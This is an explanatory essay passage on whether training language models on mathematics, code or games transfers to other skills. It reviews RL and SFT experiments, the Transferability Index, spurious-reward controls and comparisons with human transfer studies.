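A hint can help to tell the last two apart. Banerjee and colleagues suggested that working children imagine an abstract sum in a familiar, concrete setting. This should have helped if the children had merely failed to notice that their market skills applied, but accuracy fell slightly, by about two percentage points. A hint to round numbers to make them easier also had almost no effect. Schoolchildren who received hints on the market word problem did no better than those who had a second try without hints.

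The causes can also occur together. A student who fails the tumour puzzle without a hint may not have noticed the connection. One who still fails after a hint may understand the idea too narrowly, in terms of soldiers and roads, to apply it to rays.

We can't tell from the chess trials which cause was responsible, because they measured only whether examination or test scores rose. Chess and mathematics share a few things, such as coordinates on a grid and the relative values of the pieces, and pupils may have learned these without connecting them to their schoolwork. Sala and Gobet suggest that teachers make such links explicit, for example by using the chessboard to introduce graphs. To find out whether chess contributes anything to such a lesson, researchers would need to compare the lesson with an equally long one on graphs that uses a street map instead.

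## Training models on mathematics and testing them elsewhere

Schools hoped that chess lessons would improve children's mathematics. Similarly, AI developers train models heavily on mathematics and hope that this will improve the models' other abilities. Researchers can test this more directly than the effect of chess lessons, because they can train copies of the same model in different ways.

### Why developers train on mathematics and code

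Reinforcement learning requires a model to make many attempts, so developers favour subjects in which a program can score them. In one experiment described below, a model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems and repeated this 140 times, making about 1.1 million attempts in total. A person grading one attempt a minute would need more than 19,000 hours to grade them all.

Developers call these automatic scores verifiable rewards, because a fixed procedure can decide whether an answer is right. Raschka (2025) explains in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that mathematics and code are the typical subjects. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy lists three conditions for letting a model "practice" a task in this way. The model must be able to start again and make many attempts efficiently, and an automatic process must be able to score them. An arithmetic problem meets all three conditions,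 but a negotiation with a supplier meets none, since nobody can rerun it, it takes weeks, and people may disagree about how well it went.

Checkable answers are therefore a second cause of uneven abilities, besides data density, unless the practice transfers to other subjects. The two causes can also reinforce each other. Most of the experiments below use a training method called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem:

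advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. A model may therefore gain little from this kind of practice in a subject with little training data, even if a program can check the answers.

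### One model trained in two ways

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 models that do well in mathematics with the versions that existed before the mathematical training. They used three groups of tests: mathematics, other reasoning (such as coding, science and planning), and what they called non-reasoning (which included answering questions about a passage and following exact instructions).

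The detailed results cover nine models trained by SFT and six trained by RL. On the non-reasoning tests, all nine SFT models got worse on average, while five of the six RL models improved. But all six RL models began as base models, which have had only pretraining, while seven of the nine SFT models had already learned to follow instructions and so had more skill to lose. On IFEval, the instruction-following test, Qwen2.5-7B scores 47.4% as a base model and 80.0% in its instruction-trained version.

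Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with one base model, Qwen3-14B, and one set of 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, a larger model wrote out solutions, the researchers kept those with correct final answers, and one copy of the base model learned to imitate them. For RL, another copy made its own attempts and received a reward when the final answer was right. The scores, in per cent, were:

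| Test | What it involves | Before | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | Varied mathematics problems | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
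| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies became much better at competition mathematics, but the SFT copy got worse on all four non-reasoning tests. Its score on a coding test also fell from 29.7% to 21.9%, while the RL copy's score rose to 40.6%.

In one example of how SFT could do this, the researchers asked for a resignation email, with instructions to repeat the request first. The RL copy repeated the request and wrote the email. The SFT copy, which had learned to imitate long mathematical working, produced more than 3,000 tokens going back over what the instructions meant.

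RL also changed the model's predictions less than SFT did. Huan and colleagues measured this with KL divergence, which is 0 when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token. On instruction-following prompts, the RL copy's divergence from the original was 0.019, compared with 0.283 for a second SFT copy that had imitated shorter solutions. However, the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, was 50 times higher for SFT than for RL. Some of the damage may therefore come from larger adjustments rather than from imitation itself.

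### What the Transferability Index measures

To sum up results like these, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. The relative gain on a test is the change in score divided by the original score:

relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

The index compares average relative gains:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

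An index of 0 means no average gain elsewhere, and 100 means the relative gains elsewhere were as large as those in mathematics. A negative index means the model improved in mathematics but got worse elsewhere.

The RL copy's relative gains on the four mathematics tests were 3.285, 3.086, 0.454 and 0.211, averaging 1.759. Its gains on the four non-reasoning tests were 1.820, 0.093, 0.012 and 0.140, averaging 0.516. Dividing 0.516 by 1.759 and multiplying by 100 gives 29.3.

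CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, accounts for about 88% of that figure, contributing 1.820 to a total of 2.065. Without CoQA, the index would be 4.6.

The same rise in points is a larger relative gain when the starting score is lower. A rise of 18.2 points is a 182% gain from a starting score of 10.0, but would be only a 26% gain on IFEval, where the starting score was 69.2. Relative gains can therefore be misleading. The smallest model in the audit, with 1.5 billion parameters, has the highest non-reasoning index, 104.5, because its CoQA score rose from 0.3 to 1.3 and its HaluEval score from 1.1 to 2.1. Its other two scores fell, and so did its average across the four tests.

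A model can also start with a low score because of the form of its answers. The standard version of Qwen3-14B, which its developer trained for general use, scores 44.1 on CoQA when it answers directly and 2.6 when it thinks at length first, although it has the same knowledge in both cases. The RL copy's gain on CoQA may therefore be mostly elicitation, with the model giving answers that the scoring program could recognise.

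The index for other reasoning has a similar weakness. The paper reports 79.6 for the RL copy and 68.6 for the SFT copy, but the individual scores give about 84 and 86, so the two methods are almost level. Most of each figure comes from one planning test, on which the original model scored 10.7 and both copies scored above 65. The individual results are more informative than the index. RL on mathematics did no harm on these tests and was followed by gains of 11 points in coding and 15 in graduate-level science.

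### Experiments with less transfer

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, and found almost no transfer outside mathematics. The models improved on mathematics tests that were not in the training set, but models of every size had almost flat scores in coding and science throughout training. Some of the larger models, especially those with 14 billion parameters, got worse at logic puzzles.

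These tests had 164 to 200 questions each, so a single score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points. That is enough to hide a small benefit, but a gain of 11 points in coding should have been visible. The models could also write at most 4,096 tokens per answer during training, a quarter of Huan and colleagues' limit. If learning to write out longer reasoning is part of what transfers, these models had less opportunity to learn it.

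In another experiment, mathematics seemed to help with puzzles and hurt coding. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B by RL on one of two sets of 10,000 problems. One set contained general mathematics problems. The other was CountDown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The base model's scores, in per cent, were:

| Test | Before | After general mathematics | After CountDown |
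|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 70.1 | 82.0 | 23.8 |
| MBPP (coding) | 64.8 | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| Knights and knaves (logic) | 17.9 | 26.7 | 21.4 |
| Zebra puzzles (logic) | 0.3 | 21.5 | 21.1 |

Li and colleagues report that after training on general mathematics, average puzzle performance rose from 9.1% to 24.1% and average coding performance fell from 67.5% to 60.6%. Neither average describes the results well. Scores on the two coding tests moved in opposite directions, although both tests ask for short programs. MBPP prompts included three worked examples and HumanEval prompts had none, so the training may have changed how the model responded to examples more than how well it could program.

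Most of the puzzle gain comes from zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out facts such as each person's nationality and job. Training on code raised the base model's score on these from 0.3% to 31.2%, more than either kind of mathematics did. The instruction-trained version already scored 31.5%, and mathematics lowered this slightly. So the base model probably gained by learning to give a usable answer, which almost any training might have taught it. The knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some speakers always lie, are better evidence for transfer. General mathematics raised both versions' scores on them, from 17.9% to 26.7% and from 10.1% to 25.0%.

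Later studies also disagree about which subjects help which. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training a small Qwen model on any of four subjects improved its mathematics, but its scores in logic and puzzles rose mainly when it trained on those subjects. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated guaranteed minimum scores for models trained on one subject and tested on another. Nine of the twelve pairings improved on the base model. Training on mathematics helped with every other subject, but training to write database queries did not help with mathematics.

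### Two models and the same problems

These studies used different models, problems and tests, any of which could explain the disagreement. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, kept the problems the same and changed the model. They took the mathematics problems from the experiment by Huan and colleagues and used RL to train both Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B on them. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

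| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling other software) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

On 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model's score rose while the other's fell, although a few of those changes were smaller than one point. This is evidence against any simple rule that training on mathematics helps planning or hurts tool use. Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, while Qwen was a base model, and Gemma's mathematics improved much less. The result doesn't show which difference between the models mattered.

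The Qwen half of the experiment also nearly repeats the one by Huan and colleagues, with the same base model and almost the same training. The scores for following instructions and spotting invented facts each fell by nearly seven points, whereas both had risen in the earlier experiment. The CoQA score rose more than it had before, from 11.8 to 53.6. With these scores and a slightly different set of mathematics tests, the Transferability Index is about 125, four times the earlier figure, even though two of the four non-reasoning scores fell.

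### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues suggest an explanation for why RL on mathematics can improve performance on some other tasks and worsen it on others. In their account, a model first chooses a strategy and then applies it to the particular problem. RL on mathematics makes the model more likely to choose strategies that worked in training, even on other tasks. Performance therefore improves on tasks that need those strategies and declines on tasks that need strategies that training made less likely.

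Suppose a model uses algebra with probability 0.5, enumeration (trying every case) with probability 0.3, and lookup (recalling a stored fact) with probability 0.2. Training favours algebra and enumeration equally. In the limit of very long training, lookup disappears and the other two keep their relative sizes, so the model divides each by their total of 0.8:

- Algebra rises from 0.50 to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.
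- Enumeration rises from 0.30 to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.
- Lookup falls from 0.20 to 0.

If the model always carries out its chosen strategy correctly, its success rate on a new task that needs enumeration rises from 0.30 to 0.375. On a task that needs lookup, it falls from 0.20 to 0. On a task that either algebra or lookup could solve, it falls from 0.70 to 0.625, even though training made the model more likely to choose algebra. These changes depend on how likely the model was to choose each strategy before training, so training on the same problems can affect two models differently.

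Real training stops earlier, and a new task only partly resembles the old ones. For this case, Cheng and colleagues multiply each strategy's probability on the new task by a factor:

factor = (probability on the training problem after training / probability before)ᶜ

*c* measures how similarly the model represents the two tasks. When *c* is 0, the probabilities on the new task don't change. Suppose that *c* is 0.5, and that training on one problem cuts the probability of lookup from 0.2 to 0.02 and multiplies the probabilities of the other two strategies by 1.225. On the new task, the factors are then about 0.32 for lookup and 1.11 for the others. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, lookup falls from 0.20 to about 0.07 and enumeration rises from 0.30 to 0.35.

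To test whether RL changes a model's strategies, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after training, and had another AI model sort them by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, Qwen used three methods before training, and all 16 answers after training used just one of them.

In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a method that was absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The model may have learned these methods during training, but 16 answers are too few to show that the original never used them. A method that the original used 2% of the time would be missing from 16 answers about 72% of the time.

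Tests with many attempts per problem also suggest that much of the improvement comes from eliciting abilities the model already had. On the 2024 AIME problems, training raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 15.7% to 33.5%. But given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model solved 27 of the 30 at least once and the trained model solved 25. On a test of planning how to move boxes, however, training raised the number of problems solved at least once from 34 to 51 out of 100. Even that gain may not reflect a new ability, because a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, which training could raise.

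### Why SFT tends to forget more

RL rewards any method that reaches the right answer, while SFT rewards only the method in the example solution. If the teacher in the example above solved every problem by algebra, SFT would in the limit train the model to use only algebra. Enumeration would fall from 0.30 to 0, whereas RL would have raised it to 0.375. The model would then fail on every task that needs enumeration, even though enumeration would also have solved some of the training problems.

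RL also trains a model on answers it produced itself, so it tends to strengthen what the model was already inclined to do. A teacher's solutions may be written in a way the student would rarely choose. Cheng and colleagues trained both of their models by SFT on solutions from a larger Qwen model. The Gemma model got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, and the Qwen model got worse on 10. The researchers think the damage was smaller for Qwen because the teacher came from the same family and probably had similar tendencies.

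Two smaller pieces of evidence also favor RL over SFT. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that RL on mathematics alone damaged other abilities less than SFT did, although its gains outside mathematics were limited. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to theorems, then tested it on school word problems, where its answers were already in the right format. SFT left its score at about 83%, and adding RL raised it to 88%.

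But SFT isn't always worse. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the SFT copy of Qwen beat the RL copy by 63.0% to 33.1% on the 2024 AIME and by 56.1% to 47.3% on graduate-level science. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues found that SFT on logic puzzles alone improved a model's results on hard mathematics.

Some apparent forgetting may also be a failure to answer in the required form. Both SFT copies scored exactly 0.0% on HaluEval, which requires a "Yes" or "No" answer. A model that answered "Yes" every time would presumably get some questions right, even if it had lost all knowledge of the subject. Huan and colleagues found that the standard version of Qwen3-14B scored 70.7% on this test when answering directly and 5.5% when thinking at length. The SFT copies had learned to think at length, so they may have kept more of their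 knowledge than the scores suggest.

### What the strategy account assumes

Cheng and colleagues prove their results for a much simpler system than a real language model. They assume that:

- The model has a fixed list of strategies that all tasks share, and each answer uses one of them.
- Training changes the model's preferences but not the way it represents problems internally.
- Training on one problem does not interfere with what the model learns from another.
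- Practice on mathematics does not change how well the model carries out a strategy on the new task.

The exact results in the example also depend on very long training and on the two favoured strategies solving the same number of relevant training problems. If enumeration solved slightly fewer than algebra, it too would eventually fall to 0.

The assumption about carrying out strategies has some outside support. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) tested models on mathematics after reinforcement learning on artificial tasks. It concluded that a preference for certain approaches transfers, but the skill to carry them out still requires practice in the new subject. If so, a model that learns to break mathematics problems into cases might try the same with a contract dispute, without knowing any more law than before.

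The word "strategy" is also used broadly. In one ToolUse question, the original Qwen correctly made a single request for facts about axolotls. After training on mathematics, it made the same request, then invented further exchanges and repeated the request, so the test marked it wrong. This looks more like a habit of continuing to write than a choice between doing algebra and looking up facts.

To predict transfer, researchers would need to know in advance which strategies the new task requires and how often the untrained model uses each one. Cheng and colleagues counted strategies for Qwen on questions in mathematics, coding and science, but not for Gemma, and not for planning and tool use, where the two models clearly diverged. Their explanation of that divergence is therefore open to the same objection as that of Thorndike and Woodworth, who named a shared element only after seeing their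 results.

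## Training models on games and testing them on mathematics

Chess lessons had no measurable effect on English schoolchildren's mathematics, but several teams report that language models got better at mathematics after practising games. Some of these games, such as Snake and tic-tac-toe, seem even less related to school mathematics than chess. Either models transfer skills more widely than people do, or the training improved their scores without teaching them any mathematics.

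### Snake and rotated objects

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images and text, on two games. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a ten-by-ten board, and a snake dies if it hits the edge, itself or the other snake. The model received each position as a picture and a text description, and earned a reward for naming the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it compared two pictures of an object and had to decide whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. Neither game included equations or worked solutions.

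The researchers then tested the model on three groups of questions with pictures: mathematics, geometry, and arithmetic about scenes made of three-dimensional blocks. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Training | Mathematics | Geometry | Block scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 |
| Snake, RL | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 |
| Snake, RL, no hints in the prompt | 48.0 | 50.1 | 80.4 |
| Snake, RL, random moves as the "right" answers | 47.5 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
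| Snake, SFT | 38.0 | 32.1 | 71.5 |
| Snake and Rotation, RL | 50.6 | 57.1 | 81.7 |

Xie and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on Snake raised the average score by 12.3 points (the scores in the table imply 13.2), while supervised fine-tuning on the same game lowered it by 1.9. But about 70% of the gain from reinforcement learning came from the block scenes, and the mathematics score rose by only 1.7 points.

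Even that small gain depended mostly on hints that another AI model had written for the prompts. One hint was to find the nearest apple by calculating Manhattan distances, which means adding the horizontal steps to the vertical ones. Without the hints, training on Snake raised the mathematics score by 0.3 points.

The gain on block scenes may not be specific to games either. Six other models trained from the same base on various reasoning problems scored between 65.1% and 83.4% on these questions, although some had been trained on similar questions.

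The paper also compares MM-Eureka, a version of the same base model trained on mathematics, with the model trained on both games. The game-trained model scored 0.5 points higher in mathematics and 28.7 points higher in geometry. Most of the geometry gap comes from one test, on which MM-Eureka scored 3.8% and the base model 45.6%. MM-Eureka scored 53.1% on the other geometry test, so its low score more likely came from giving answers in a form the scoring program could not read than from a loss of skill in geometry.

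The two games helped with different parts of mathematics. On the MathVerse test, the Snake model did better on questions about algebraic expressions and coordinates, and the Rotation model did better on angles and lengths. The common-elements theory could have predicted this, because Snake takes place on a grid and Rotation asks for an angle. But overall scores on the test rose very little, from 49.0% before training to 51.1% for the Snake model and 50.4% for the Rotation model.

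### Games against itself

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found larger gains with text-only models. Their models played tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a tiny form of poker with three cards. In these zero-sum games, one player's gain is the other's loss. Each model played both sides, so its opponent improved as fast as it did.

The tests were six sets of mathematics problems, a graduate-level science exam and a broad exam covering many subjects. For comparison, other copies of each model learned by SFT from 25,000 games played by a larger model. The average scores, in per cent, were:

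| Model | Before | After SFT on games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Here SFT on games helped four of the five models, so the harm it did in the Snake experiment is not a general rule.

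The three base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points from self-play. The Llama model, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained 2.0, and the DeepSeek model, which had already trained on reasoning problems, gained 1.4. Playing only Kuhn poker raised Qwen3-4B from 34.0% to 43.4%, nearly as much as playing all three games did. Each player in Kuhn poker holds one card and chooses whether to bet, call or fold. It seems unlikely that such a simple game could teach a model to solve competition mathematics that it could not solve before.

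### Better planning but no better at school mathematics

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) reports much less transfer to mathematics. Its researchers used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either a small version of Tetris or Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

| Test | Before | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6×6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
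| Tetris, one type of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld (planning), text version | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, two-dimensional version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on each game improved performance on the other, on some planning problems and on shopping tasks, but not on school mathematics. Scores for database queries fell. The mathematics result is weak evidence against transfer, because the model already got 89.5% of the word problems right and had little room to improve.

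After training on Sokoban, the model's score more than tripled on the two-dimensional version of Blocksworld but hardly changed on the text version. The model may have become better at reading grids, which both Sokoban and the two-dimensional version require, rather than at planning in general, which should have raised both scores.

Logic puzzles seem closer to mathematics than Tetris is, but the evidence that training on them improves mathematics is also thin. In *LogicPuzzleRL*, Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on seven kinds of puzzle, including sudoku, and its average on seven mathematics tests rose from 44.5% to 48.2%. The whole gain came from three tests, where the percentages correspond to 2 more correct answers out of 30, 3 more out of 40 and 13 more out of 91. Of the other four scores, one rose by about a point and three fell slightly. Training on a single kind of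 puzzle usually raised the average by about a point or less, and training on zebra puzzles lowered it.

### Games compared with mathematics and code

In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on games works better than training it on the usual subjects. They used the same RL method to train one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games drawn as grids of text symbols, another on 100 hard mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems.

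The researchers then gave every copy the same 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection that includes algebra, geometry and logic puzzles. The untrained model got 56.0% right. Training on code raised this to 59.0%, mathematics to 62.3% and games to 63.5%.

The copy trained on games scored 1.2 points higher than the copy trained on mathematics, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 2.0. That interval accounts for chance variation in the choice of test problems, but not in training. Each copy came from a single training run, so repeating the training could reverse the order.

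The ranking also depended on how the researchers scored the models. The copy trained on games scored higher when answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long, but the copy trained on mathematics scored higher when the limit was about 2,000 or 8,000. Even at the longest limit, the mathematics copy solved slightly more problems at least once in three attempts (74.7% compared with 74.2%).

On competition mathematics, the game-trained copy did no better than the original, getting 78.4% of its attempts right compared with 78.6%. Its results in fixing software bugs were inconclusive, with a small gain on one test and a small loss on another. So training on games helped with short puzzles, including ones that are not games, but there is no sign that it helped with harder mathematics.

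### What the games could have taught

These games could not have taught a model trigonometry or the theorems that an olympiad solution relies on, so the models must have learned those in pretraining or other earlier training. If the elicitation reading is right, playing games only changed how the models used this knowledge, for example by making them reason longer or put the answer where the scoring program looks for it.

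Two findings support this reading. In the Snake experiment, four design choices, including the hints and the request to name the worst move, raised the scores and also lengthened the model's answers. In one variant of self-play, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average score on the general tests fell from 44% to 40%.

In GlyphBench, however, the answers became shorter. The game-trained copy used about 7,700 tokens per answer, down from 12,100, and the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 22.6% to 6.5%. If half of the newly completed answers were correct, they would add 8 points, slightly more than the whole gain of 7.4. Training on mathematics and code also reduced the number of cut-off answers, so the reduction doesn't explain why training on games worked better.

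If both longer and shorter answers can count as elicitation, the idea risks becoming as flexible as the common-elements theory. But it does predict that gains should be largest in base models, which have had the least practice at using what they know, and that gains should shrink if the model without game training gets a better prompt, more room to write or more attempts. The self-play results fit the first prediction. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a point related to the second, that RL should at least improve models more than careful prompting does, since prompting requires no training.

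Games might also teach a general habit that is useful in mathematics. Liu and colleagues give the example of casework. A model playing poker works out what happens if it folds and then what happens if it calls, and it solves an equation by trying *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Late in training, an AI classifier found casework in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. But mathematicians use casework all the time, so the pretraining data surely included it. Training on games may have made the model choose casework more often, as the strategy-selection account of mathematical training would suggest.

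### Random rewards as a control group

RL can raise a mathematics score even when the rewards contain no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics problems with different rewards. On MATH-500, where the model had scored 49.4%, the gains were:

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
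| An answer that matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Any answer, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that real rewards did. They can't have taught the model which answers were right, so they must have changed how it used abilities it already had.

One such change was that the model wrote its reasoning as Python code more often, although it could not run the code. Before training, it did this in about 65% of its answers. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with any of these rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more.

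If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, increasing the share of the more accurate kind to 90% would have raised the overall score to 0.9 × 60.9 + 0.1 × 28.0, or about 57.6%. That is a gain of 8 points, well short of the actual gain of 21.4, so other things must have changed too.

Random rewards should push any habit up about as often as down. Shao and colleagues attribute the imbalance to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A habit with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit only restricts downward pushes, which must stop at 0.72. Over many random pushes, habits that are already common tend to become more common.

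Researchers still disagree about this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes two alternatives. The first is that the model had memorised parts of the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that uninformative rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers. The second alternative is that stronger models benefit more. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) argues that random rewards can help even on tests that a model has not memorised.

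The effect is much weaker outside this setting. Llama and OLMo models either gained little from random rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training cutoff, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

A training run with random rewards serves the same purpose for models as an active control group does for people. Expecting to improve isn't a factor for models, but training can change the length and format of their answers whatever the reward. Training a second copy with the same games, prompts and number of updates, but random rewards, shows how much of the gain comes from the training procedure alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points, which was 7.7 more than the copy trained with random rewards.

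Of the game experiments, *Play to Generalize* has the clearest control of this kind. When random moves were labeled as the correct answers in Snake, scores barely changed, except for a 2.7-point rise in geometry. The correct answers therefore mattered, which rules out the simplest form of the elicitation reading, in which RL with any reward would raise scores. But this doesn't show that the model learned anything new, because rewards for good moves can encourage a model to reason carefully in a way that random rewards can't.

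Liu and colleagues had a partial control. They trained a model against an opponent that moved at random, and the model's performance collapsed. But its own moves still affected whether it won, so the rewards weren't random in the same sense. *GlyphBench* compared training on games with two other kinds of training, which controls for the general effects of RL but not for those of uninformative rewards. *lmgame-Bench* and *LogicPuzzleRL* mainly compare the trained model with the untrained one, much like studies of people that have only a passive control group.

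### What a convincing demonstration would need

Researchers would need to test base models from several families to show that games teach models something new that helps with mathematics. Most of the experiments above used Qwen models, and Qwen2.5 is the family in which random rewards have worked best. A gain that also appeared in Llama and OLMo models would be harder to attribute to a quirk of Qwen's pretraining.

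Each of these models would also need a matched run with dummy rewards, preferably repeated a few times. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a study of training on logic problems, for example, kept the data, the model and the amount of training the same and changed only the reward. Random rewards lowered the average score on other tests by 1.33 points, and rewards for format alone lowered it by 0.03. Neither reproduced the benefit of training with the real reward.

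This control is imperfect because both dummy runs shortened the model's answers, from about 1,700 tokens to 1,200 and 900, so part of the difference between real and dummy rewards could come from the amount of reasoning. Researchers could check this by comparing the models at equal answer lengths.

Finally, the test should include problems that the original model can't solve even with many attempts. Otherwise, an improvement may only mean that training made an existing ability more reliable. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests using random-reward training to find out what a model can already do. A simpler check is to give the original model hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem.

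Maniparambil and colleagues came closest to meeting this condition. They trained an OLMo model only on logic puzzles and tested it on 100 very hard mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. The original model solved 16 of them at least once. After SFT on puzzle solutions from a stronger model it solved 23, and after RL on puzzles it solved 29. In another version of the RL stage, which gave a bonus for correct solutions that the model would previously have been unlikely to write, it solved 36.

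That more than doubled the number of problems solved, but 32 attempts are too few to show that the original model could not solve the rest. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 32 nearly three-quarters of the time. The final model also rarely succeeded on the 16 problems that it solved and the version without the bonus did not, with 24 successes in 512 attempts, or an average of 1.5 per problem. When success rates are this low, which model solves a given problem depends partly on chance.

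The original model's solutions to these problems also averaged only about 3 reasoning steps, compared with about 20 after SFT. It may have failed because it rarely reasoned at length, not because it lacked the ability. Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the gains to better searching and checking with knowledge the model already had. A stricter test would be to start with a model that already writes long solutions, train it on puzzles, and check whether it can then solve any problems it failed in 1,024 attempts before the training.

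## Whether the human evidence predicts what models will do

Steve Faloon's months of practice with digits did nothing for his memory for letters, and chess lessons did not improve English pupils' mathematics. Some people conclude from results like these that language models should stay weak at whatever their developers have not trained them on. They reason that narrow practice rarely makes people better at loosely related tasks, and that training a model is much like narrow practice.

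The evidence about people is good, at least for short courses of practice. The comparison between human practice and model training is much more doubtful. If that comparison fails, the conclusion about models could still be true, but experiments on models would have to support it.

### Two students of programming

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave a version of the argument in November 2025, in Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests and still made strange mistakes in ordinary use. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. One possible explanation was that developers choose reinforcement learning tasks with the public tests in mind.

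Sutskever compared two students. One practises contest programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, but even more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and generate more.

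This is a good reason to distrust contest scores, but it isn't evidence about transfer. Suppose a score is the sum of aptitude and practice, and both students score 90. If practice contributed 50 points for the first student and 10 for the second, their aptitudes are 40 and 80. The second student's higher aptitude makes them the better bet, even if the first student's practice also helped with other kinds of programming. To learn about transfer, we would have to compare the same student with and without the 10,000 hours.

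Sutskever's broader claim was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The experiments on chess and memory can't support this, because they show that people transfer little of what they learn to other tasks. If models only shared that limitation, they would be no worse than people. Sutskever mostly meant that people learn new skills from little experience and then perform them reliably. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, even though the lessons won't improve unrelated skills such as chess.

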